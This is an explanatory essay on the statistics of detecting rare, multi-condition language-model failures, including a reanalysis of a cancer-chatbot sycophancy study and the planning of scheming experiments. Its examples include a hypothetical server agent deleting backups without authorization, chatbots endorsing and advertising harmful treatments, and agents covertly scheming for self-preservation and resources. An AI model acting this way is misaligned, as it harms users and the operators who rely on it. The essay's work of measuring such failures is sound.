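# Statistical power for detecting high-order interactions in rare, random language model failures

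## What an interaction is and how a rare failure is counted

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. It limits what experiments can show about the failures of language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots and, as agents, operate other software. Many of these failures are rare and appear in one run but not in the next identical one. Some may occur only when several conditions coincide. An experiment with too few runs is likely to miss this, so the failures will seem to depend on one or two conditions even when they require more.

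Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers behaves well when it has a deadline, broad permissions, or conflicting instructions. But when all three conditions hold at once, it deletes a backup without authorization in one run out of a hundred. A tester who tries the full combination ten times has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing the deletion.

Each of the three conditions is a *factor*, and each setting of a factor, such as deadline or no deadline, is a *level*. A *cell* is a combination of one level from each factor, so three two-level factors make 2×2×2 = 8 cells. The *scenario* is the task in which testers vary the factors, here the server job. A *repeat* is another run of the same scenario in the same cell. A *k-way interaction* is the part of the joint effect of k factors that remains after accounting for all effects of fewer factors. Its *order* is k, so the effect of a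 single factor has order one. Low-order means order one or two.

An experiment that runs all the cells has a full factorial design. The alternative is to change one factor at a time. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a seven-task benchmark of agents, does this with task variants that change permission, clarity of instructions or stakes. This isolates the effect of each change, but only at one setting of everything else. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected to single-factor experiments for this reason in the 1930s, writing that they throw "no light whatever" on interactions (quoted in Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, 2026).

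*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a full factorial experiment on agents with three factors: urgency, the loss of safety constraints from the agent's working memory, and the availability of an unauthorised action. Five models ran six scenarios five times in each of the eight combinations of factors, or cells, for a total of 1,200 runs and 150 per cell. Failures clustered in the two cells where the constraints were missing and the action was available, and the rate there reached 55%. Runs in the four cells without an available action could not fail, so part of this interaction follows from the design. Five repeats are plenty for a failure rate of 55%. A failure with a rate of 1% would occur once or twice on average in the 150 runs of its cell, and would not occur at all in about a fifth of such experiments.

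### Why identical runs end differently

A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that at each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding program usually draws the next token at random from them. In their toy example, a customer-service agent at a temperature of 1 looks up the order with probability 63.7% and denies the request with probability 1.9%. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring tokens. The probability of denial is 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw can change everything after it, including which tool an agent calls.

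At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, but outputs can still differ. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the scores are rounded. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one ranks first. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, gave a small model the same inputs alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 (about one in 500) changed, all of them near ties, and none changed when the inputs ran alone a second time. A changed token can affect the tokens after it, and on school mathematics problems, without the remedy they were testing, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Agents also read databases and web pages that change between runs, and no decoder setting controls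 those.

The variation also affects whether models refuse harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, the labels differed across the five runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, they differed for 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of these differences come from noise in the labelling, which explains at least 9 of 81 changes for one model at temperature zero.

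For rare failures, the random draw probably matters more than the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical differences markedly affect tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but have a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. If a failure begins with a token that has a probability of 1%, a test at temperature zero will usually hide the failure rather than make it reproducible.

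Each cell has a probability of failure, which testers can only estimate from counts. A short run of successes is weak evidence that this probability is low. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that overstep their delegated authority, notes that a cell with no failures in ten runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

### One table, two scales

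The following rates, invented for illustration, extend the server example. The agent now also fails occasionally in the other seven cells.

| Instructions | Permissions | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Narrow | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Consistent | Broad | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Conflicting | Narrow | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Conflicting | Broad | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A tester who starts from the top left cell and changes one factor at a time sees nothing above 0.2%.

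The deadline adds 0.1 percentage points in the first and third rows, 0.2 in the second and 0.8 in the fourth. The average of the four, 0.3 points, is its *main effect*. The deadline adds 0.1 points more under broad permissions than under narrow ones when instructions are consistent, and 0.7 points more when they conflict. The average of these two differences, 0.4 points, is the two-way interaction of deadline and permissions. The gap between them, 0.6 points, is the three-way interaction of deadline, permissions and instructions.

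The same steps work in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. A rate of 0.1% has log odds of −6.91, and a rate of 1.0% has −4.60. Adding 0.69 to the log odds doubles the odds, which almost doubles the rate when failures are rare.

| Effect | Percentage points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, main effect | 0.3 | 0.93 |
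| Deadline × permissions, consistent instructions | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Deadline × permissions, conflicting instructions | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| Deadline × permissions, averaged | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Three-way interaction | 0.6 | 0.92 |

In the second line, where the instructions are consistent, a deadline alone raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and so do broad permissions alone. If these effects added up, the two factors together would give a rate of 0.3%. The actual rate is 0.4%, so the factors interact when effects are measured in percentage points. They don't interact in log odds, because each factor doubles the odds and doubling 0.1% twice gives 0.4%.

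Both answers are valid. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define interaction for yes/no outcomes on three scales (differences, ratios of rates and ratios of odds) and point out that if it is absent on one scale, it must be present on another. This holds only if both factors have an effect, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states. Percentage points suit an operator who wants to know how many extra incidents a combination will cause. Log odds suit someone who wants to know whether one condition multiplies the risk by the same amount whatever the others are. Researchers have to name the scale before seeing the data, because otherwise they can often report whichever answer they prefer.

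Some interactions remain on any scale that keeps the order of the values. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on genes and environments, gives the example of a factor that raises an outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. The three-way interaction in the table also remains on any such scale, because conflicting instructions do not change the rate in the first three comparisons but raise it from 0.4% to 1.0% in the last.

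### The standard error of an interaction

In log odds, the *interaction contrast* for three factors is a signed sum over the eight cells. Cells with one or three of the risky conditions count as plus, and cells with none or two count as minus. (The classical formulas of Frank Yates, which Walwyn and colleagues set out, also divide the sum by four. This shrinks the estimate and its standard error alike, so no test result depends on it.)

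The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. For a cell with failure probability $p$ and $n$ independent runs, the observed rate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. A small change in the rate changes the log odds by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives, approximately,

$$\frac{1}{np(1-p)} = \frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)},$$

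which is one over the expected number of failures plus one over the expected number of non-failures. The cells are independent, so their variances add whether a cell enters with a plus or a minus:

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_{\text{cells}} \left(\frac{1}{\text{failures}} + \frac{1}{\text{non-failures}}\right)}$$

If every cell in the table has 1,000 runs, the expected numbers of failures are 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 2, 2 and 10. The reciprocals of these counts add up to 4.35, and the reciprocals of the non-failure counts, each close to 1,000, add another 0.008. The standard error is the square root of the total, 2.09, and almost all of it comes from the failure counts.

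The two cells with a single expected failure together contribute almost half of the total variance, while the cell with ten contributes only 0.1. Even unlimited further runs of the bad combination would lower the standard error only from 2.09 to 2.06, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the comparison cells, where failures are rarer. With so few expected failures in those cells, nearly four out of five studies of this size would have at least one cell with no failures, and the formula would then divide by zero. The formula also assumes that all runs are independent, which repeated runs of one scenario are not.

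### Significance, power and the smallest detectable effect

An estimate is statistically significant when it is so far from zero that chance alone would rarely produce it. The *significance level* is the probability of getting a significant result when no effect exists. At the usual two-sided 5% level, the estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction.

Now suppose the effect is real. Estimates from repeated studies would scatter around the true value, and for 80% of them to pass the threshold, the true value has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect that the design would detect with 80% power.

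For the study with 8,000 runs, the smallest interaction detectable with 80% power is 2.8 × 2.09, or about 5.8 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by roughly 350. To produce it, the cell with all three conditions would have to fail in more than half of its runs, about as often as the agents of Ying and colleagues did in their worst cells. The interaction in the table is 0.92. By the same approximation, the test has 7% power to detect it, barely above the 5% false positive rate. Raising the power to 80% would take about 40,000 runs in every cell.

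Low power also inflates the effect estimates that reach significance. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman gives the example of a true effect of 0.7 standard errors, for which power is 10%. The significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true effect, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance.

The same 8,000 runs give more power to detect the deadline's main effect than the three-way interaction. As an undivided signed sum, the main effect has the same standard error of 2.09, but all four comparisons point in the same direction and add up to 3.7, which gives a power of about 43%. A study of this design would therefore detect the main effect about six times as often as the interaction, even though 10 of the 24 expected failures come from the single cell where all three conditions meet.

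## A three-factor test of chatbots on cancer questions

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, ran a full factorial experiment in which 125 of 1,272 conversations were unsafe, a far higher failure rate than in the server example. They tested whether chatbots give worse answers about cancer treatment when the user's question contains a mistaken belief, and whether the format of the conversation changes that effect. Mistaken beliefs clearly made the answers worse (P < .001). The test of whether format changed that effect, a three-way interaction, gave P = .57. (A P value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if no effect exists.) Even with 125 failures, the interaction test had little chance of detecting anything but a very large interaction.

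The treatments were 15 alternative therapies, such as colloidal silver and black salve, and 15 standard ones, such as mastectomy and chemotherapy. The positive and negative wordings differed only in a few key words, such as "effective" and "ineffective". A model received the same five messages either in one conversation (multi-turn) or as separate prompts, with no memory of the others (single-turn). In order, the messages request information, relay a friend's testimonial, ask a leading question about safety, thank the model for advice it may not have given, and ask for promotional text for a blog.

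Kouzy and colleagues tested 14 models from six vendors once on each of the 120 combinations of treatment, wording and format. In either format, five responses count as one conversation. They excluded 408 of the 1,680 planned conversations because a response had failed or was cut off. This left only 38 of 120 conversations for DeepSeek R1 Distill, the model with the highest unsafe rate.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored each conversation on a 12-point scale. A conversation counted as unsafe if it scored five points or fewer or contained a critical failure, such as endorsing a harmful treatment. Critical failures occurred in 111 of the 125 unsafe conversations, and in 105 of those the chatbot wrote promotional content. The outcome therefore mostly measures whether the chatbot agreed to write an advertisement, as judged by a grader that makes errors.

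### The headline result is a two-way interaction

Kouzy and colleagues call a question *misaligned* with the evidence if it promotes an alternative treatment or casts doubt on a standard one, and *aligned* if it does the reverse. Responses were unsafe 14.4% of the time (93 of 644) when the question was misaligned and 5.1% of the time (32 of 628) when it was aligned, an odds ratio of 3.14.

This looks like the main effect of a factor called framing, but a question's framing depends on the combination of treatment and wording. Positive wording, for example, is misaligned for colloidal silver but aligned for chemotherapy. The results for the four combinations, with both formats pooled, were as follows.

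| Treatment | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 50 of 324 (15.4%), misaligned | 5 of 319 (1.6%), aligned |
| Standard | 27 of 309 (8.7%), aligned | 43 of 320 (13.4%), misaligned |

Framing compares one diagonal of this table with the other, as a two-way interaction does. By calculation from these counts, positive wording multiplies the odds of an unsafe conversation by 11.5 for alternative treatments and by 0.62 for standard ones. The interaction contrast is the difference between the logarithms of those two odds ratios. It is 2.92, with a standard error of 0.54, which is 5.4 standard errors from zero. The logarithm of the published odds ratio, 3.14, is also 5.4 standard errors from zero, because the two calculations test nearly the same thing.

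The main effects are smaller. Pooled over treatments, the unsafe rate was 12.2% with positive wording and 7.5% with negative wording. Pooled over wordings, it was 8.6% for alternative treatments and 11.1% for standard ones. A tester who asked only approving questions would have missed most of the unsafe answers about standard treatments, and one who asked only skeptical questions would have concluded that models handle alternative medicine very well.

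The framing effect is an interaction between treatment and wording, so the headline result supports the claim that, for these 14 models and this script, these failures depend on at least two factors jointly. The test of framing × format is therefore a test of a three-way interaction, treatment × wording × format. If framing were listed as a single factor, the same two results would be a main effect and a two-way interaction. Because the order of an interaction depends on the list of factors, a claim that failures are low-order has little meaning without that list.

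### What P = .57 leaves open

The published counts are enough to redo the three-way test.

| Framing | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 66 of 312 (21.2%) | 27 of 332 (8.1%) |
| Aligned | 25 of 305 (8.2%) | 7 of 323 (2.2%) |

Misaligned framing multiplies the odds of an unsafe conversation by 3.0 in the single-turn format and by 4.0 in the multi-turn format. The ratio of these odds ratios is 0.75. If format made no difference to the effect of framing, the true ratio would be 1 and its logarithm zero. The logarithm of the estimate is −0.29, and its standard error is

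$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{66}+\frac{1}{246}+\frac{1}{27}+\frac{1}{305}+\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{280}+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{316}} = 0.50.$$

The estimate is 0.57 standard errors from zero, which gives the published value of P = .57 (the two numbers are equal by coincidence). The match with the published value shows that the published test treated all 1,272 conversations as independent.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.28 to 2.0, and a test at the 5% level would not reject any value in it. At the lower end, misaligned framing would raise the odds 3.5 times as much in the multi-turn format as in the single-turn format. At the upper end, it would raise them twice as much in the single-turn format. Either would be a large interaction, since the whole effect of framing is a factor of about three. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that the ratio probably lies in this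 range. It does not show that failures depend on at most two of the three factors, and Kouzy and colleagues do not claim that it does. An equivalence test could show that an interaction is negligible, but only if the whole interval lay within limits set in advance.

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.50 = 1.4 in log odds, so the experiment had at least 80% power only if the true ratio was at least about 4 or at most about 1/4. More than half of the variance comes from the 1/7 term for the seven unsafe conversations in the safest cell. Fewer unsafe conversations in that cell would have reduced the power further.

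Analyzing all eight cells would not improve the test. Suppose each of the four cells above splits into two equal halves, one for alternative and one for standard treatments, with the same failure rate in both. The signed sum then has eight terms instead of four, so the contrast doubles. Each half has half the failures, so each reciprocal doubles, and there are twice as many reciprocals. This makes the variance four times as large, so the standard error also doubles and the test result stays the same.

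The halves are unequal in this study. Only five conversations that questioned alternative treatments were unsafe, and the eight-cell analysis divides them between two formats, so one of those cells has at most two unsafe conversations. Even with the most favorable split that the published totals allow, the standard error would be about 1.16, more than double 0.50.

### Why the two-way effect was so much easier to find

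*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, by Gelman, derives the factor of 16 in two steps. In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, because it is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half the data. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the same ratio for the main effect, so a study needs 4² = 16 times the data to detect the interaction with the same power.

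The factor depends heavily on the assumed size of the interaction. If a treatment works three times as well in one group as in the other, the interaction equals the main effect and the factor is 4. If it works in one group only, the factor is 1. Gelman regards half the main effect as a reasonable default for a treatment whose effect is fairly stable. That default suits many medical trials but not failures that require several conditions at once, where the interaction can be larger than any main effect, as with treatment and wording in the cancer study.

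The standard error is 0.21 for the effect of framing and 0.50 for its interaction with format, a ratio of 2.3. If the effect of framing differed between formats by half its average size, its odds ratios would be about 2.4 in one format and 4.2 in the other. Calculated from the published counts, the experiment's power to detect this difference was 21%. Detecting the effect of framing with 80% power would have taken about 350 independent conversations, compared with about 7,600 for this interaction.

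### The same counts in percentage points

Misaligned framing adds 13.0 percentage points to the unsafe rate in the single-turn format and 6.0 in the multi-turn format. The difference between these increases is 7.0 points, with a standard error of 3.3, a 95% interval from 0.6 to 13.4, and a P value of about .03. These figures don't account for the similarity between conversations with the same model. The same 125 failures therefore yield a three-way interaction that is significant when measured in percentage points but far from significant in log odds.

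The estimates even point in opposite directions, since framing adds more percentage points in the single-turn format but multiplies the odds by less there. In *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, Simonsohn (2017) explains how this happens. A probability cannot go below zero or above one, so the curve that links log odds to probability is flat near both ends and steep in the middle. Any factor that moves a case along the curve changes how much every other factor can add to the probability. Simonsohn calls the resulting interactions mechanical and contrasts them with conceptual interactions, in which one factor really alters the influence of another.

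In the cancer study, the mechanical part is enough to explain the gap. A model with no interaction in log odds, fitted to the four counts, predicts a gap of about 8 points, slightly more than the 7.0 observed.

Simonsohn would also choose the scale based on the question. A hospital that counts unsafe answers would look at the difference per hundred conversations. The multi-turn format was associated with about 13 fewer unsafe conversations per hundred under misaligned framing and 6 fewer under aligned framing. The log odds leave largely unresolved whether format changes how strongly a mistaken belief sways a model. Simonsohn's distinction assumes that influences add up in log odds when they don't affect each other. This is a convenient convention, and nothing in the cancer data confirms it for chatbots.

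Two further cautions apply to the P value of .03. Kouzy and colleagues tested the interaction with a logistic regression, which works in log odds, so the percentage-point result comes from reanalyzing the same data on a different scale. They also mention that the single-turn format may be harder simply because some messages, such as "Thank you for your advice," make little sense as separate prompts, which could explain the format effect.

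### Fourteen models, not 1,272 independent tests

The rate of unsafe conversations ranged from 0.8% for the three safest models to 36.8% for DeepSeek R1 Distill. DeepSeek R1 Distill and Gemma 3 4B together produced 56 of the 125 unsafe conversations across the 14 models. Another conversation with Gemma 3 4B would therefore provide more information about that model than about chatbots in general.

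Kouzy and colleagues checked their headline result with generalized estimating equations, a method that works out the uncertainty from the variation between groups of related observations, here the models. The odds ratio hardly moved, from 3.14 to 3.04. But its 95% interval widened from 2.07–4.78 to 1.32–7.01. By calculation from the published intervals, the standard error in log odds doubled from 0.21 to 0.43, so the variance is four times as large. Statisticians call this ratio of variances the design effect. The 1,272 conversations carry about as much information on framing as 320 independent ones would. (The clustered analysis also adjusts for format, so the comparison is not exact.)

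If the three-way test lost as much precision, its interval would widen from 0.28–2.0 to about 0.11–5.3, and 80% power would require a true ratio of about 16. With the interaction measured in percentage points, the P value would rise from .03 to about .28.

The actual loss could be smaller or larger. Every model saw both framings, so a model's general tendency to give unsafe answers largely cancels out when the framings are compared. The interval is probably wider mainly because the effect of framing varies between models. For the interaction, the loss depends on how much the framing × format effect varies between models, which the published tables don't give. Some models had only one unsafe conversation in about 120, too few to estimate an interaction for each of them separately. The clustered analysis also doesn't account for variation between treatments. The same 30 treatments appear under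 every model, so if one is unusually easy to advertise, it will produce related failures across all 14 models.

### What a significant result would have meant

With a standard error of 0.50, an estimate had to be at least 0.98 from zero in log odds to be significant, which means a ratio of odds ratios above about 2.7 or below about 0.38. If the true ratio was 1.5, any significant estimate would have exaggerated the effect.

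Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures of this danger. The *Type S* (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The *exaggeration ratio*, or expected *Type M* (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. For a true positive effect $D$ and a standard error $s$, with normally distributed estimates,

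$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{s}-1.96\right) + \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{s}-1.96\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The term with $-D/s$ is the probability of a significant estimate in the wrong direction. Dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate.

The next table applies these definitions to the three-way test. The standard error comes from the published counts and assumes that all conversations are independent. The last column shows the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring direction, converted back into a ratio. A true ratio below 1 gives the same results as its inverse.

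| True ratio of odds ratios | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration in log odds | Typical significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7% | 11% | 5.3 times | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 2% | 3.0 times | 3.4 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.1% | 1.9 times | 3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | below 0.1% | 1.3 times | 4.2 |
| 4 | 79% | below 0.1% | 1.1 times | 4.8 |

For true ratios between 1.25 and 2, the typical significant estimate stays near 3.5 because it mostly reflects the significance threshold. If the true ratio is 1.5 and a hundred teams run this experiment, about 87 will report no significant three-way interaction and 13 will report a very large one. Neither result describes the true interaction accurately, and a reader who counts the reports will conclude that failures are usually low-order. If clustering doubles the standard error, power is only 28% for a true ratio of 4, the same as the table gives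 for a ratio of 2.

Studies with power in the middle of the table are not unusual. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of its medical trials at 13%, with an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies the same measures to comparisons between language-processing systems, where both errors grow as test sets get smaller.

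The calculation needs the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed value come from outside the study. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (P = .015, standard error 3.3 points). Using the survey's own estimate as the true effect would give a power of almost 70%. But earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of around one point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, about 40% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the size of the difference 25-fold on average.

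*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence on framing and format. The study gave eight models 6,614 pairs of medical questions, with the same trial abstracts for both questions in a pair. When one question was positive and the other negative, the two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence in 72.0% of cases, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question, a difference of 0.22 in log odds. Multi-turn conversations amplified the effect of framing. The same pattern in the cancer study would give a ratio below 1, and the estimate there is 0.75. The size of the effect carries over only loosely, because one study measured agreement and the other safety. Still, if the three-way interaction were as large as Yun and colleagues' whole framing effect, the cancer study would have 7% power (the first row of the table).

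Not everyone finds these measures useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, recommends testing against a minimum effect of interest rather than focusing on signs. It also recommends reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, calls the idea of Type S errors conceptually incoherent. Gelman himself wrote in *more on my paper with john carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use these tools directly, because he prefers not to summarize results by significance.

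The advantage of the critical effect size is that readers can compute it from the standard error without guessing the true effect. For the three-way test, it is a ratio of 2.7, or 0.38 in the other direction. A significant estimate must therefore be large, but estimating how much of that size is exaggeration requires an assumption about the true effect.

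## Planning a scheming experiment when almost no run fails

The cancer study had 125 failures to analyze, but experiments on *scheming*, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want, may produce almost none. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested agents in four realistic settings. Each setting gave the agent a chance to pursue something useful for almost any other goal, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources or protecting its current goals from change. They varied three properties of the agent (its model, standing instructions and tools) and three of the environment (the stakes, the oversight and how far the agent could influence the outcome).

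According to Elstner's summary of the results, the baseline rate of scheming was near zero except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a rate of 3% in one setting. Instructions written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, though instructions from real products rarely did. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%. Twenty runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference that large with more than 90% power.

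The baseline is much harder to study. A rate of 3% could mean 3 failures in 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, or 30 failures in 1,000 runs, with an interval from 2.0% to 4.3%. If a team plans for 3% and the true rate is 0.6%, it will get a fifth of the failures it expected. Just showing a difference between a model that schemes in 3% of runs and one that never does takes about 260 runs of each model for 80% power, using Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

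### How many failures each order needs

The standard error of an interaction contrast depends almost entirely on the number of failures in each cell. This gives a simple rule for planning. A design with $k$ two-level factors has $2^k$ cells. Suppose a team expects $D$ failures in total and the failure rate is similar in every cell. Each cell then has $D/2^k$ expected failures, so the variance of its log odds is about $2^k/D$. The contrast adds up $2^k$ of these variances:

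$$SE \approx \sqrt{2^k \cdot \frac{2^k}{D}} = \frac{2^k}{\sqrt{D}}$$

For 80% power, the true effect $L$ has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Squaring both sides and solving for $D$ gives

$$D \approx \frac{7.85 \cdot 4^k}{L^2}.$$

Each additional factor in the interaction therefore quadruples the number of failures needed to detect an effect of the same size. The table applies the formula to a twofold effect ($L = 0.69$). At order one, a condition doubles the odds of failure. At order two, a second condition doubles the first one's odds ratio, and at order three, a third condition doubles that ratio of odds ratios.

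| Order | Failures needed | Runs at a 3% failure rate | Runs at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 2,200 | 65,000 |
| 2 | 261 | 8,700 | 261,000 |
| 3 | 1,046 | 34,900 | 1,046,000 |
| 4 | 4,182 | 139,400 | 4,182,000 |

These are totals for the whole experiment, and they stay the same if the design adds more factors, as long as the analysis averages the contrast over them. An experiment with four factors and 4,182 expected failures can therefore test all four orders.

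With two levels each, the six factors of Hopman and colleagues would give 64 combinations. If the team ran each one 100 times and the failure rate was 3% throughout, it would expect 192 failures in 6,400 runs. It could then detect a main effect that multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a two-way interaction with a ratio of 2.2. A three-way interaction would need a ratio of 5, and a four-way interaction a ratio of 25. These figures don't include any correction for multiple tests, although the design contains 15 two-way and 20 three-way interactions. They also assume that every combination has the highest baseline rate the researchers found.

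The formula gives the smallest standard error possible for a given number of failures, because the sum of the reciprocals is smallest when all cells have equal counts. For the interaction of framing and format in the cancer study, which has four cells and 125 failures, the formula gives a standard error of 0.36. The actual standard error was 0.50, mainly because the safest cell had only seven failures.

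A team could try to correct this by running the safer cells more often. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, prove that giving each treatment to half of the units is close to optimal whatever the order of the interactions. Their result assumes equal noise in every cell, but the log odds of a rare failure are noisier in safer cells. For the interaction contrast, the best number of runs in a cell is proportional to one over the square root of its failure rate. In the server example, reallocating the 8,000 runs this way would only reduce the standard error from 2.09 to 2.00.

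An experiment that is too small also tends to favor simple explanations. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* reports simulations of factorial trials with two drugs. When both drugs contributed substantially, detecting both effects with 80% power required an eightfold increase in sample size. Smaller trials were much more likely to detect an effect of only one drug than of both. These were main effects, which are easier to detect than an interaction.

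### The dispute over the factor of 16

With Gelman's factor of 16, sample sizes increase much faster with order than in the table above, because Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. A study with 80% power for the main effect then has only 10% power for the interaction.

Other statisticians argue that interactions are no harder to detect than main effects. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, points out that in a 2×2 experiment each of the three contrasts adds two cells and subtracts the other two, so the main effects and the interaction involve the same amount of noise. In its simulations with 40 subjects and equal coefficients, all three had about 35% power. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* (Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues,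 2022) relied on the same argument to test six changes to feedback reports for clinicians. The researchers calculated that 500 participants would give 90% power to detect a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and equal power for interactions of any order "of the same magnitude".

Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they appear to disagree because they code the two levels of a factor differently. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* simulates 1,000 data points. With levels coded as −0.5 and +0.5, the standard error is 0.63 for a main effect and 1.26 for the interaction. With levels coded as −1 and +1, it is 0.31 for both. The second coding divides the main effect and its standard error by 2, and the interaction and its standard error by 4. The ratio of each estimate to its standard error stays the same, so the power does too.

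The −1/+1 coefficient of a k-way interaction is $L/2^k$, and its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{D}$ for every order, so equal coefficients give equal power. But equal coefficients imply very large interactions. In the study by Wright-Hughes and colleagues, a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations has a coefficient of 0.15. If a two-way interaction also has a coefficient of 0.15, one change to the report has an effect of 0.6 standard deviations when the other change is present and no effect when it is absent. With an interaction of the size Gelman assumes, the two effects would be 0.375 and 0.225.

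The choice between these assumptions determines the sample size. The next table starts with a condition that doubles the odds of failure and shows how many failures are needed at each interaction order under three assumptions. The last column extends Gelman's assumption beyond two factors by halving the effect again at each order.

| Order | Equal −1/+1 coefficients | Equal effects in log odds | Effect halves with each order |
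|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 65 | 261 | 1,046 |
| 3 | 65 | 1,046 | 16,700 |
| 4 | 65 | 4,182 | 267,600 |

In the first column, the interaction ratios are 4 for the two-way interaction, 16 for the three-way and 256 for the four-way. With 65 failures, a team can detect interactions this large but few smaller ones.

The dispute is therefore about which effects are plausible. MRC CBU accepts that interactions may often be smaller in practice, as Gelman assumes by default, and assumes equal sizes only because it lacks other information. Wright-Hughes and colleagues assumed that interactions of four or more factors were negligible, although they had calculated that their sample could detect large ones.

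None of these defaults comes from data on language model failures, but a team can avoid them by choosing the smallest interaction that would matter in practice. Suppose it wants to detect a combination of three conditions that has ten times the odds of failure of the other seven cells, which all have the same rate. The formula for equal rates gives 95 failures, which is too few because most failures now occur in the worst cell, where they add little precision. Applying the standard error formula to the actual cells gives about 180 expected failures, with 105 in the worst cell and 10.5 in each of the other seven. If the rate in the other cells is 1 in 1,000, this takes 84,000 runs.

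### A failure that occurs in only one cell

The most extreme interaction is a failure that occurs with probability $q$ when all $k$ conditions hold and never otherwise. In percentage points, the −1/+1 coefficient of any effect is the average over all cells of the failure rate multiplied by the effect's sign in that cell. Only one of the $2^k$ cells has a rate above zero, so every coefficient, including those of the main effects, is $q/2^k$. Shyamal and colleagues' formula for converting between codings gives the same result.

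With three conditions and $q = 1\%$, each coefficient is 0.125 percentage points. As differences between rates, the coefficients correspond to a main effect of 0.25 points for each condition, a two-way interaction of 0.5 points for each pair and a three-way interaction of 1 point. The interactions are larger than the main effects, the reverse of Gelman's default. All seven estimates have the same ratio to their standard errors, so a test has the same power to detect any of them.

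When almost no run fails, a failure that requires three conditions together can look like three separate effects. Suppose that four runs fail, all in the cell where all three conditions hold. If the analysis estimates each cell's variance from its own observed rate, the seven cells without failures add no variance, and every contrast is about two standard errors from zero. All three main effects are then significant at the 5% level. A team that tests only main effects would report that each condition raises the failure rate, which is true on average but omits that the other two conditions must also hold.

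A model with main effects only would predict a failure rate of 0.5% in the worst cell, half the true value, and 0.25% in each of the three cells with two conditions, where no run can fail. Adding the two-way interactions raises the prediction for the worst cell to 0.875% and brings every other prediction within 0.125 percentage points of zero. Some of these predictions are negative, which is impossible for a rate but common in linear models. A model without the three-way interaction can therefore match the data closely even though every failure requires all three conditions.

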